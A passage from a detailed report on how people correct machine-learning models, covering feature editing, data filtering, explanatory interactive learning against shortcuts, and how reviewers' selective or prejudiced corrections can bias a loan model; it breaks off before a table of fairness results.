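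The practitioners worked with film reviews and 500 examples in total. In the simulations, editing gave a slight average gain on film reviews and also on small samples, so the practitioners' poor result doesn't seem to come from an especially hard task. Editing also helped models that the researchers had restricted to very simple patterns, but those models still performed poorly.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues cite Raghavan and others, who found that feedback on features improved text classifiers that had at most 50 labelled documents. They also cite Das and others, who found that feedback from real users helped less than ideal feedback and made some training methods perform worse than they did without it.

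The result applies to a narrow kind of editing. Participants had no stake in the classifier and could only keep or remove single words, so they could not add a fact that the model lacked. A loan officer who asks the lender to add "has a signed contract for next season" to the loan model is offering new information, which may help no matter how many old records there are. However, someone would first have to collect that fact for past applicants.

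Anyone who edits features needs three separate sets of data, like those Wu and colleagues used. The lender could train on one set of emails, let officers check their edits against a second (the development set) and keep a third for the final test. Wu and colleagues warn that some interactive tools provide no development set, so users fit the model to the test data without any sign that something is wrong. If officers look at the third set, change the model and look again, they will need a fourth set for the final test.

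### Filtering the training data

People can also change a model by choosing the data it learns from. They might leave out a column, such as blood pressure, or every patient over 80. The program then retrains the model on the remaining data. Users can do this without knowing how the model works, but they need to know how the data was produced and which patients each filter removes.

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and other health workers to improve the accuracy of a model that predicts diabetes. Half filtered the data by hand, choosing which variables to include and setting upper and lower limits for them. The others chose from automated corrections for problems such as outliers or too few diabetic patients. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they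 liked.

In the manual group, 84% of participants beat the model's original accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. On average, 71% of each participant's attempts succeeded in the manual group and 51% in the automated group. Filtering by hand took more clicks, but the two groups trusted the system about equally. Some participants in the manual group worried about damaging medical data.

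This looks like a much better result than Wu's, but Bhattacharya and colleagues don't specify which records they used to measure accuracy, and that matters. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers strongly suggests that they used the test set. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) used a similar system with records from 768 patients and showed participants its accuracy on the test set. Participants had 15 minutes to raise that accuracy and could retrain the system repeatedly. The researchers asked them to finish by switching to the highest-scoring version.

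The test set in that experiment therefore worked like Wu's development set. It was separate from the training records, but participants looked at it to choose their changes. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) warn in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* that data used this way are effectively more training data, and that the problem can grow as users get more freedom to change the model.

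When people can try several changes, a large share of them can succeed by chance. If a change with no real merit has an even chance of raising the displayed accuracy, someone who tries three unrelated changes has an 88% chance of beating the original at least once. Luck alone doesn't explain why the manual group did better, since both groups made similar numbers of attempts. But manual users had more settings to adjust, which gave them more ways to fit the records used to calculate the displayed score.

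If the 2025 system measured accuracy as the 2024 one did, the two results don't conflict, because Wu's practitioners also raised the score they could see. When Wu and colleagues then checked 2,500 other reviews, the gain had not carried over. Neither experiment with health workers reports a similar check, so it isn't known whether their models would have predicted diabetes better in new patients.

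Filtering could still work better than editing words. The diabetes records contained many zeros that made no medical sense. A nurse knows that no living patient has a blood pressure of zero, but a program may treat the zero as a real measurement. The nurse's knowledge should also help with new patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that giving users direct control over training data can cause overfitting or introduce bias. They recommend that AI specialists validate the changes and that systems let users reverse them.

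The same filter can be right for one column and wrong for another. A zero in a loan applicant's winter income might mean that somebody left the field blank, or that the applicant does seasonal work, such as picking fruit. If an officer removes all records with a zero there as errors, the model loses most of what it could have learned about seasonal workers. Accuracy may appear to rise if the filter also removes such records from the test set. The lender should therefore apply a filter only to the training records and compare the old and new models on the same unfiltered test set.

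### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can mislead a model even when the user is well informed and the test set is sound. Daee and colleagues studied cases where people see a model's estimate before giving their own. Their answers then include some information already in the model, and a system that treats those answers as independent evidence counts that information twice.

Suppose the lender's model estimates from 100 past loans that 60% of a certain group of seasonal workers repay. An officer who used to work at another bank remembers 20 similar loans, of which 40% were repaid. Pooling all 120 loans gives

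(100 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.40) / 120 = 0.567

But the officer sees the model's 0.60 first and adjusts towards it, reporting 0.55. If the system treats this answer as the officer's independent experience of 20 loans, it calculates

(100 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.55) / 120 = 0.592

The estimate should have fallen by 0.033 but falls by only 0.008. Three-quarters of the effect of the officer's knowledge is lost because the officer's answer mostly repeated the model's.

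To repair this, the system has to work out what the officer would have said without seeing the estimate. If it knows that the officer gave the displayed figure three times as much weight as personal experience, it can solve

0.55 = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × own view

which gives 0.40, and pooling that with the model's 100 loans gives 0.567. The difficulty is that the system rarely knows how much weight a person gave to the display.

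Daee and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people combine their own evidence with the model's estimate as probability theory prescribes. The strength of a person's own evidence is then the odds they report divided by the odds they saw, where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose the model shows a 0.89 probability that the word "best" is useful for predicting a product's rating, and the user answers 0.90. The odds rise only from about 8 to 9, so the user has added very little evidence, and the probability should be 0.90. A system that treats the answer as new evidence multiplies 8 by 9 and gets a probability of almost 0.99.

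The method was tested on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. A model trained on only 500 reviews predicted star ratings from 824 words and phrases. University students and researchers used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words was to be useful. The sliders started at the model's estimates for 22 people and at zero for another 23. The table shows the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews, where lower is better.

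| Feedback used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Users did not see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| Users saw the estimates, and the system took their answers at face value | 1.744 |
| Users saw the estimates, and the system corrected for them | 1.705 |

The correction improved predictions for all 22 people and increased the benefit of their feedback by over 40%. The displayed estimates had clearly influenced their answers. For example, the model gave "recommend" a 0.16 chance of being useful. People who saw this estimate answered 0.74 on average, compared with 0.84 for those who didn't.

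In this experiment, unlike in Wu's, feedback on words helped with new reviews. The model had few examples relative to the number of words, a condition in which Wu's simulations also found a benefit. Participants gave their feedback in a single round and never saw an accuracy score, so they couldn't tune their answers to it. The system also weighed each answer against the data, whereas Wu's program removed any word a participant rejected.

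People don't combine probabilities perfectly, and Daee and colleagues note that a slider's starting position can pull answers towards it. The lender can avoid modelling these effects by asking officers for their view before showing them the model's prediction. But this could make labels less accurate if Rosenthal and Dey are right that people label more accurately when they can see the prediction. For emails, where an officer's careful judgement is close to the ground truth, fewer slips may justify some loss of independence. An officer's loan forecast is useful mainly for what it adds to the model's, so the lender should record it before showing the prediction.

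## Feedback on the model's reasons

A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Relabelling the case doesn't help, because the label is already right. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites models that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital tags in chest X-rays, and others that diagnosed skin cancer from bandages in photographs.

Suppose 90% of the training X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 10% of those from hospital B do, because hospital A treats sicker patients. A model that uses only the hospital tag is right in 90 of 100 cases. It does just as well on a held-out test set from the same two hospitals, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. At a third hospital, the tag doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the model's predictions are no better than guesses. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious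 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions image quality as another shortcut in models that diagnose pneumonia or dementia.

### Correcting reasons step by step

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's stated reasons as well as its answers. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced the idea with a method called CAIPI, which repeats four steps:

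1. The program picks an unlabelled case, and the model predicts its label.
2. A separate program, the explainer, highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. CAIPI uses one called LIME, which varies the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
3. The user checks the answer and the highlighted parts. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the answer is right but a highlighted part is irrelevant, the user marks that part.
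4. The program turns the marks into training material and retrains the model.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the user's time runs out. The two main ways to carry out the last step are penalising the model for using the marked inputs and adding training cases in which those inputs vary.

### Penalising the use of marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss:

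L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k, j | Numbers for the training cases, the possible answers and the inputs |
| yₙₖ | 1 if k is the right answer in case n, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The model's probability for answer k in case n |
| xₙⱼ | The value of input j in case n, such as the brightness of one pixel |
| Aₙⱼ | 1 if the user marked input j as irrelevant in case n, otherwise 0 |
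| ∂/∂xₙⱼ | How fast the quantity after it changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly |
| θᵢ | The model's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | The weights of the two penalties |

The term before λ₁ penalizes wrong answers. The λ₁ term grows when a small change in a marked input would change the model's probabilities. The λ₂ term keeps the parameters small, which is a common way to reduce overfitting.

Take a model with two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, and x₂ is 1 if it has hospital A's tag. The training data contain a sick patient with both and a healthy patient with neither. Two models fit these patients equally well:

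shadow model: z = −2 + 4x₁
tag model: z = −2 + 4x₂

Both models give the sick patient a 0.881 probability of pneumonia and the healthy patient 0.119. For the sick patient, each model has a loss of −log 0.881 = 0.127 before any penalty, so the labels alone give no reason to prefer either one.

Now a doctor marks the tag as irrelevant on the sick patient's X-ray. With only two possible answers, the derivative in the formula is w₂(1 − 2ŷ), where w₂ is the tag's weight and ŷ is the probability of pneumonia. The shadow model's w₂ is zero, so its penalty is zero. For the tag model, the squared derivative is (4 × (1 − 2 × 0.881))², or about 9.3. If λ₁ is 0.01, the tag model's loss rises to 0.220 while the shadow model's stays at 0.127. The λ₂ part is the same for both, so training now favours the shadow model.

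Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values on spare data. That fails if the spare X-rays carry the same tags, because a model that relies on the tags will still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the loss from wrong answers. In their tests, missing that balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty left the model no more accurate than guessing.

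The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, adding a grey square to a corner of each. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the model was right on 99.6% of the training pictures and 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a model trained and tested on ordinary digits. The researchers marked the squares themselves, so the experiment shows how well the method can work when the marks are perfect.

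### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI adds copies of the case to the training data instead of changing the loss. In each copy, the marked input has a different value but the label stays the same. If the user marks m inputs and the program makes c copies for each, the training data grow by c × m cases.

For the sick patient, the program would add a copy with the shadow but without the tag, still labelled "pneumonia". The shadow model gives this copy a probability of 0.881 and a loss of 0.127. The tag model gives it 0.119 and a loss of 2.127, so retraining reduces the model's reliance on the tag. A linear model can give the original and the copy the same score only if the tag's weight is zero.

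CAIPI's replacement values can be random values, chosen alternatives or values from other cases with the same label. The choice matters because, in this example, values from other pneumonia patients would usually bring back hospital A's tag.

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on pictures of clothing with similar grey squares. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample for each training picture, and 85% with three or five. The penalty method also reached 85%. The user was again simulated, and corrected every training picture without making a mistake.

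Counterexamples work with any kind of model, whereas the penalty needs one whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which rules out decision trees. But someone has to decide how to vary the marked part. Blanking out a hospital tag is easy, but changing a loan applicant's age without changing the years in work could produce an unrealistic example, such as a person who started work at six.

### Results on plants and people

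An experiment on sugar beet showed that the penalty could correct a real scientific model. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to tell healthy leaf samples from ones infected with a fungus. One network reached 99% accuracy using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A plant scientist would find that suspicious, because some infected leaves had no visible symptoms. Heat maps of the regions important to the network's decisions showed that it identified infected samples from the agar, the jelly on which the leaves lay.

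A biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for the model's prediction. The researchers simulated the back-and-forth between expert and model by penalizing the model for relying on the background in any image. They had no test images free of the problem, so they made some by filling in the background with average values.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
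|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background filled with the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

For two equally weighted classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network scored slightly worse on the original test but depended much less on the agar. The correction only partly worked on ordinary colour images. None of the settings the researchers tried made the network for those images ignore the background completely, probably because the leaves provided less information at those wavelengths.

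A newer study, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026), had weaker results. It used 1,830 photographs, each of one person labelled male or female. Models for this task often rely on stereotypical cues such as background objects. The researchers again simulated the users by treating everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. They compared an uncorrected model with 22 corrected versions, measuring how well the image regions each model relied on overlapped with the person.

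| Version | Accuracy | Overlap with the person (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| Counterexamples, most accurate version | 75.4% | 0.34 |
| Counterexamples, version with most overlap | 66.1% | 0.50 |
| Penalty, most accurate version | 72.4% | 0.36 |
| Both methods, most accurate version | 74.9% | 0.46 |

Twenty of the 22 corrected versions were less accurate than the original. The largest gain was 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the 257 test photographs. Because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, the corrected versions may have lost some accuracy by no longer using shortcuts that still worked there. Unlike Schramowski and colleagues, Satriani and colleagues did not replace the backgrounds, so their results don't show how much of the loss was real damage to the model.

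They also report that errors became more evenly divided between women and men. In the version with the most overlap, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But that version made more errors overall. Per 100 test photographs, the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to 18, and that of misclassified men from about 12 to 16.

Corrections usually worked better when the model was confident and correct than when it was uncertain. This makes sense because a shortcut that works well produces confident, correct answers. Active learning, however, normally selects uncertain cases for review. A lender that asks officers to review only borderline applications could miss most of the bad reasons behind its model's decisions.

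### When the explanation misses what the model uses

A user can only mark what the explanation shows. Ross and colleagues built a dataset in which each record combined four measurements of a flower with measurements of a tumour. Their model's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the model was using them. Yet LIME's explanation highlighted only one important input, a tumour measurement, so a doctor relying on it would not have known to correct the model's use of the flower measurements.

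Explanations that use derivatives have a different weakness, which is that they can understate a feature's influence when the model is confident. In the tag model above, the probability of pneumonia changes with the tag at a rate of 4 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.42. A model with z = −10 + 20x₂ depends on the tag five times as strongly, but its probability is already so close to 1 that the rate is below 0.001, and a heat map of these rates would be almost blank. Ross and colleagues penalise the derivative of the logarithm instead, because that worked best in their tests. In this example, that derivative stays large.

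Explanations can also be unstable. Ghitu and colleagues point out that an imperceptible change to an input can greatly alter a derivative-based explanation without changing the prediction. A penalty applied at the exact training image may therefore have no effect at a nearly identical one. Their method searches for small changes to the marked inputs that make the model most sensitive to them, and penalises that worst case. It reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods, and it could work when only a fifth of the training examples were marked.

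Some cues can't appear in a useful explanation. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that models may use features people cannot notice, such as faint patterns in the pixels. Anyone who doubts an explanation can test it by changing the highlighted input, then some others, and checking which changes affect the prediction.

### When users mark the wrong inputs

Users also have to know which cues are legitimate. Agar is an easy case because it is irrelevant to diagnosing the leaf. Ross and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than others because those in the training data had received better care and so had done better. A doctor could see that something was wrong, but marking asthma as irrelevant would teach the model that it makes no difference, when it raises the risk. Users can't use such a mark to show that a cue matters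 in the opposite direction.

One advantage of marking a feature as irrelevant, instead of removing it, is that the mark can apply to only some cases. A loan officer could mark a winter without income as irrelevant for a fruit picker but not for an office worker.

A few wrong marks can make a model much less accurate. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a model to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs edited to vary the background, much like CAIPI's counterexamples. When all the edits were sound, worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and misleading cues the model handled worst, was 93.4%. When Alavi made 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other kind without changing the label, it fell to 63.4%. These faulty edits had the same effect as a user marking the bird as irrelevant.

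When nobody knows the right reasons in advance, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models in turn, penalising each one for using the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then compare models that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary digits, without anyone marking a square. Users may also hold prejudices about which cues are relevant, and such prejudices can also affect an expert's choice between finished models.

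The order in which people see errors seems to matter much less than what they know. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box supposedly showing where the model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 photographs each. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest. The boxes that participants confirmed or moved covered about 76% of the true face area on average, whatever the order. In the second experiment, 354 people did a session with a better or worse model, then a second session that was the same for everyone, in which all groups averaged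 78% coverage. The order made no difference to how much people said they trusted the model.

The timing of errors within a session had one small effect. When the photograph was difficult and the model's box was wrong, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model slightly less (19% overlap, compared with 24% in the other groups). The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones.

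Because the experiments didn't use a real model, they measured the quality of participants' feedback but not what a model would learn from it. Finding a face also takes no expertise. A tired radiologist marking regions of a lung could be more sensitive to order, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Corrections in ordinary language

People often think of a reason as a sentence, not as a set of marks. Majumder, He and McAuley (2022), in *INTERFAIR*, built a system that accepts sentences. It predicts a person's profession from a short biography and shows how much each word contributed to the prediction and how much it reveals the person's gender. A user might type that "Angela Lindvall" is a woman's name. A language model, GPT-3, converts this into a rating of high (1), low (0) or unchanged for each word's gender score. The system then updates the score:

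new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × user's rating

If α is 0.5 and the name had a score of 0.2, the new score is 0.6. The system then adjusts how much the name counts towards the profession and makes a new prediction.

Ten people used it on 500 biographies. The bias score measured how well a separate program could detect gender from the words the model had relied on, so lower was better. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 when participants had to leave the predicted profession unchanged. When they could also change predictions that seemed wrong, the score fell to 0.33 and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.2%.

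That rise equals about 25 more correct predictions. Some of it may have come from participants recognising the profession as they read, in which case they could have simply overridden the model's prediction with the correct one. The experiment didn't include plain overrides for comparison.

Beginners found sentences easier than ratings. In a pilot, five people with no training in the field found it confusing to rate words as high or low, but could easily write that a person's name is unrelated to their profession. Five others who had taken a relevant course could do both. However, translating sentences into ratings introduced errors. GPT-3 translated 72% of all the test sentences correctly, and 60% of the more complex ones.

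InterFair also keeps the model's parameters fixed and doesn't store feedback, so a user who sees the same mistake in the next biography has to explain it again. Its results show that people can improve individual outputs by explaining what is wrong with them, but not that a model can learn from such explanations.

### When another cue takes over

Even a sound correction can leave a related shortcut in place. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a hiring model, trained on past human decisions, that used gender as a predictor. Removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

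A neural network penalised for relying on a cue can also learn to represent that cue in a new way. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained bird classifiers on pictures in which every water bird was over water and every land bird over land. They compared pictures of the same birds on both backgrounds to find the pattern of internal activity that represented the background, and penalised the model for relying on that pattern. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, but only when they recalculated the pattern throughout training. When they penalised only the original pattern, the network came to represent the background through a different one, which the penalty didn't cover.

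Correcting one shortcut can also make some predictions worse, even if the model doesn't come to rely more on another shortcut. Suppose an X-ray model adds up three cues, with strengths of 3 for the lung shadow, 2 for the hospital tag and 4 for image quality. A cue counts as positive if it points to the right answer and negative otherwise, and the model is right if the total is above zero.

| Patient | Before correction | After removing the tag's influence |
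|---|---|---|
| Only image quality is misleading | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 (right) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |
| Tag and image quality are both misleading | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 (wrong) | 3 − 4 = −1 (wrong) |

The tag had been cancelling out part of the error from image quality. Removing the tag's influence helps in the worst case, though not enough to change the answer, and it makes a previously correct prediction wrong.

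Alavi proved that this happens in a simple linear model and found it in real photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting only for the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting only for the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction and 98.2% with both.

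The lender could face the same problem if officers mark an application's receiving branch as irrelevant, because the applicant's postcode may carry almost the same information. To check, the lender needs held-out applications in which the branch and the postcode support different decisions. It should compare the old and new models on each combination separately, since average accuracy could rise even if the new model is worse for applicants from one area.

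## How users push a model toward their own biases

Suppose some loan officers distrust seasonal workers. They can pass this bias to the lender's model without marking a feature as irrelevant or deleting a record. They can change correct approvals to rejections, correct errors that favoured seasonal workers while ignoring errors that hurt them, or adjust a weight or threshold until the model rejects as many seasonal workers as they expected. An auditor who compared each correction with the ground truth would catch only the wrongly changed approvals, because the other two methods don't require anyone to record a false answer.

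### Wrong corrections that reflect a prejudice

Punzi, Setzu and colleagues warn in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that stereotypes about marginalised groups may bias people's supervision of an AI system and amplify its bias. Some of the best evidence comes from Kentucky's courts. In 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no cash bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges could override the recommendation, and a 2019 study described by The Intercept (2020) found that they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with moderate scores. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

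Sentencing shows a similar pattern. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Being Black was associated with longer sentences, and the other characteristics with more lenient ones. These departures don't prove that any particular sentence was wrong, because judges may know things about a case that the algorithm's score leaves out.

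In lending, researchers disagree about how much prejudice remains. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. The researchers estimate that loan officers' discrimination kept between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from getting a loan from 2009 to 2015. But Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data that included the results of race-blind underwriting software, and found that differences in measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in rejections. Risk factors they could not observe explained at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points.

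People can also make a system's results fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) followed recruiters over 27 months and scored their candidate lists for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 with human oversight, while recruiters' own searches scored 0.813. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers' discretion narrowed racial, ethnic, gender and income gaps in investigations, compared with following the child-protection score alone. A lender therefore can't assume that its officers are either more or less biased than its tool.

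These studies measured decisions but didn't test what a model would later learn from them. If the lender retrains its model on loan officers' decisions, an applicant rejected out of prejudice becomes an example of a bad risk in the training data.

### Accurate corrections, made selectively

Corrections can skew a model even when every one of them is right. Suppose the lender's tool screens 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 700 people in each group would repay. In each group, the tool rejects 50 people who would repay (false rejections) and approves 50 who would default (false approvals). It is therefore right in 90% of cases and approves 700 people in each group.

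In group A, a reviewer then corrects 80% of the false rejections and 20% of the false approvals. In group B, these percentages are reversed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Tool's approvals | 700 | 700 |
| Approvals added by correcting false rejections | 40 | 10 |
| Approvals removed by correcting false approvals | 10 | 40 |
| Approvals after correction | 730 | 670 |
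| False rejections left | 10 | 40 |
| False approvals left | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy after correction | 95% | 95% |

The corrected labels include 30 too many approvals in group A and 30 too few in group B, a gap of six percentage points where there was none. Meanwhile, accuracy has risen from 90% to 95% in both groups, so a report on label quality would show equal improvement for both.

The gap depends on the errors that remain. If a group starts with R false rejections and F false approvals, and the reviewer corrects a share r of the false rejections and a share f of the false approvals, then

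surplus approvals = F(1 − f) − R(1 − r)

This is 50 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.2 = 30 in group A and −30 in group B. A reviewer who corrected half of each kind of error in both groups would have made the same number of corrections and reached the same 95% accuracy, with no surplus in either group.

A prejudiced officer could create the same shortfall in group B by wrongly rejecting 30 people whom the tool had correctly approved. That would lower accuracy in group B from 90% to 87%, which might alert someone who knew the right answers, whereas selective correction creates the gap while raising accuracy.

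A retrained model's features affect how much of the gap it will reproduce. If the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through something like a postcode, it can learn to favour group A. If none of its features is related to group membership, the surplus in A and the shortfall in B will tend to cancel out.

Reviewers may correct selectively without disliking anyone. Rejected applicants in group A may complain more often, which brings their false rejections to the reviewer's attention. Some errors are also much easier to see than others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, when a borrower defaults or a defendant fails to appear in court. A reviewer who learned only from defaults might correct all 50 false approvals in each group and none of the false rejections. The formula then gives a surplus of −50, so the labels would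 show five percentage points too few approvals in both groups. Because the error is the same in both groups, comparing them would not reveal it.

The fear of blame may add to this. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened when Kentucky added its lenient recommendations to the risk levels (low, moderate or high) that judges could already see. The recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, although the risk prediction method had not changed. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a defendant who reoffends if they followed a recommendation. By the same logic, a loan officer takes all the blame for a default after overturning a rejection, but risks almost nothing by letting a false rejection stand.

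People may also miss the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Uneven correction can sometimes remove a model's bias. Suppose the tool had started with 80 false rejections and 20 false approvals in group B, and so approved 60 people too few. A reviewer who corrected 80% of the false rejections and 20% of the false approvals would leave 16 of each, so the tool would approve the right number of people overall. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) makes a related mathematical argument that correcting wrong labels in a disadvantaged group lowers the model's errors for that group and so narrows the gap with others.

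In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of label error in training and test data. Measures of the gap between groups were sensitive to these errors, particularly for minority groups, even when the training method was designed to tolerate wrong labels. They also developed a way to estimate how much each training label contributes to the gap, which could help a lender decide which labels to check first. The lender would have to include cases that the reviewer left unchanged, since those contain all the remaining errors.

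### Adjusting a model until it agrees with its user

Suppose an officer believes that about half of seasonal workers are good risks, but the tool approves 65% of them. The officer lowers one weight and checks the result, then raises the threshold and checks again, and stops when the tool approves 50%. If the tool had approved 50% from the start, the officer would have changed nothing. The officer's belief decided when the search ended, so the final figure is no evidence that the belief was right. (The belief may even have come from an earlier version of the tool.)

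This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and discount the rest. Wu and colleagues found a different problem, overfitting, in which people's edits fitted a model to the few reviews they could see. A person showing confirmation bias instead fits the model to an expectation, and may do so without looking at any cases.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that confirmation bias can permanently keep a user choosing an inferior option. In their mathematical model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The more strongly the user expects an option to succeed, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. With nonzero probability, the user chooses the same inferior option every time and grows ever more certain that it is the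 best. Without the bias, the same user would choose inferior options less and less often. The proof does not show how often confirmation bias has this effect on real people.

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from an experiment in which 14 real users reshaped the way a neural network arranges categories internally. The program showed each case as a dot, and participants could drag single dots or whole clusters. Training then gave equal weight to matching the participant's arrangement and getting the labels right. Participants used their own ideas of how the categories relate. One separated aeroplanes from birds, and also wanted animals on one side and vehicles on the other.

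Geissler and colleagues note that participants sometimes reinforced these subjective structures instead of aiming for a model that generalises well. Accuracy still rose, with the best session reaching 87.3% on photographs, 1.6 percentage points more than ordinary training, and 75% on recognising activities from wearable sensors, a gain of 2.2 points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because participants saw the model's accuracy after each of their four rounds and the researchers used the same validation data for the final figures.

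The labels probably limited the damage from a mistaken arrangement. A participant who placed birds next to aeroplanes could not make the program classify a bird as an aeroplane, because half of the training goal still rewarded the right answer. The officer adjusting a threshold has no such check and can set it to approve any share of seasonal workers.

### What happened when people adjusted loan models for fairness

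In two studies, researchers asked members of the public to make a loan model fairer and then measured the result. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 700 real loan decisions, and it rejected foreigners more often than citizens. The foreigners' approval rate was 0.718 times the citizens' rate, so if the model approved 70% of citizens, it would approve about 50% of foreigners. Under a common legal test in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination.

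The researchers showed 388 people the model's decisions on 300 other applications, without telling them about this problem. Participants could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave each fact. When the researchers averaged all the suggested weights, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the legal threshold. But the 230 people who suggested weights were evenly split when their changes were applied individually, with 115 raising the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowering it, to 0.63 on average.

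The two halves gave nationality almost the same weight but differed in the weights they gave to credit risk, loan type and whether the applicant had a joint mortgage. A user can therefore make a model harsher on foreigners without changing the weight on nationality or thinking about foreigners.

Participants marked decisions as unfair 2,637 times, and about two-thirds of those marks were on approvals. Approvals of citizens received 57.6% of all marks, while rejections of foreigners received only 14.4%. Many participants judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan. If a lender had treated each mark as a correction, it would have narrowed the gap between citizens and foreigners mostly by rejecting more citizens.

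*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) used a larger public dataset and a more complex model. In the first experiment, 58 people marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change weights, but did not see how their feedback changed the model. In the second, 66 people saw the model's accuracy and two fairness measures change after each piece of feedback, and could undo their most recent feedback. The researchers also retrained a shared model on everyone's feedback. Each ratio in the table is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

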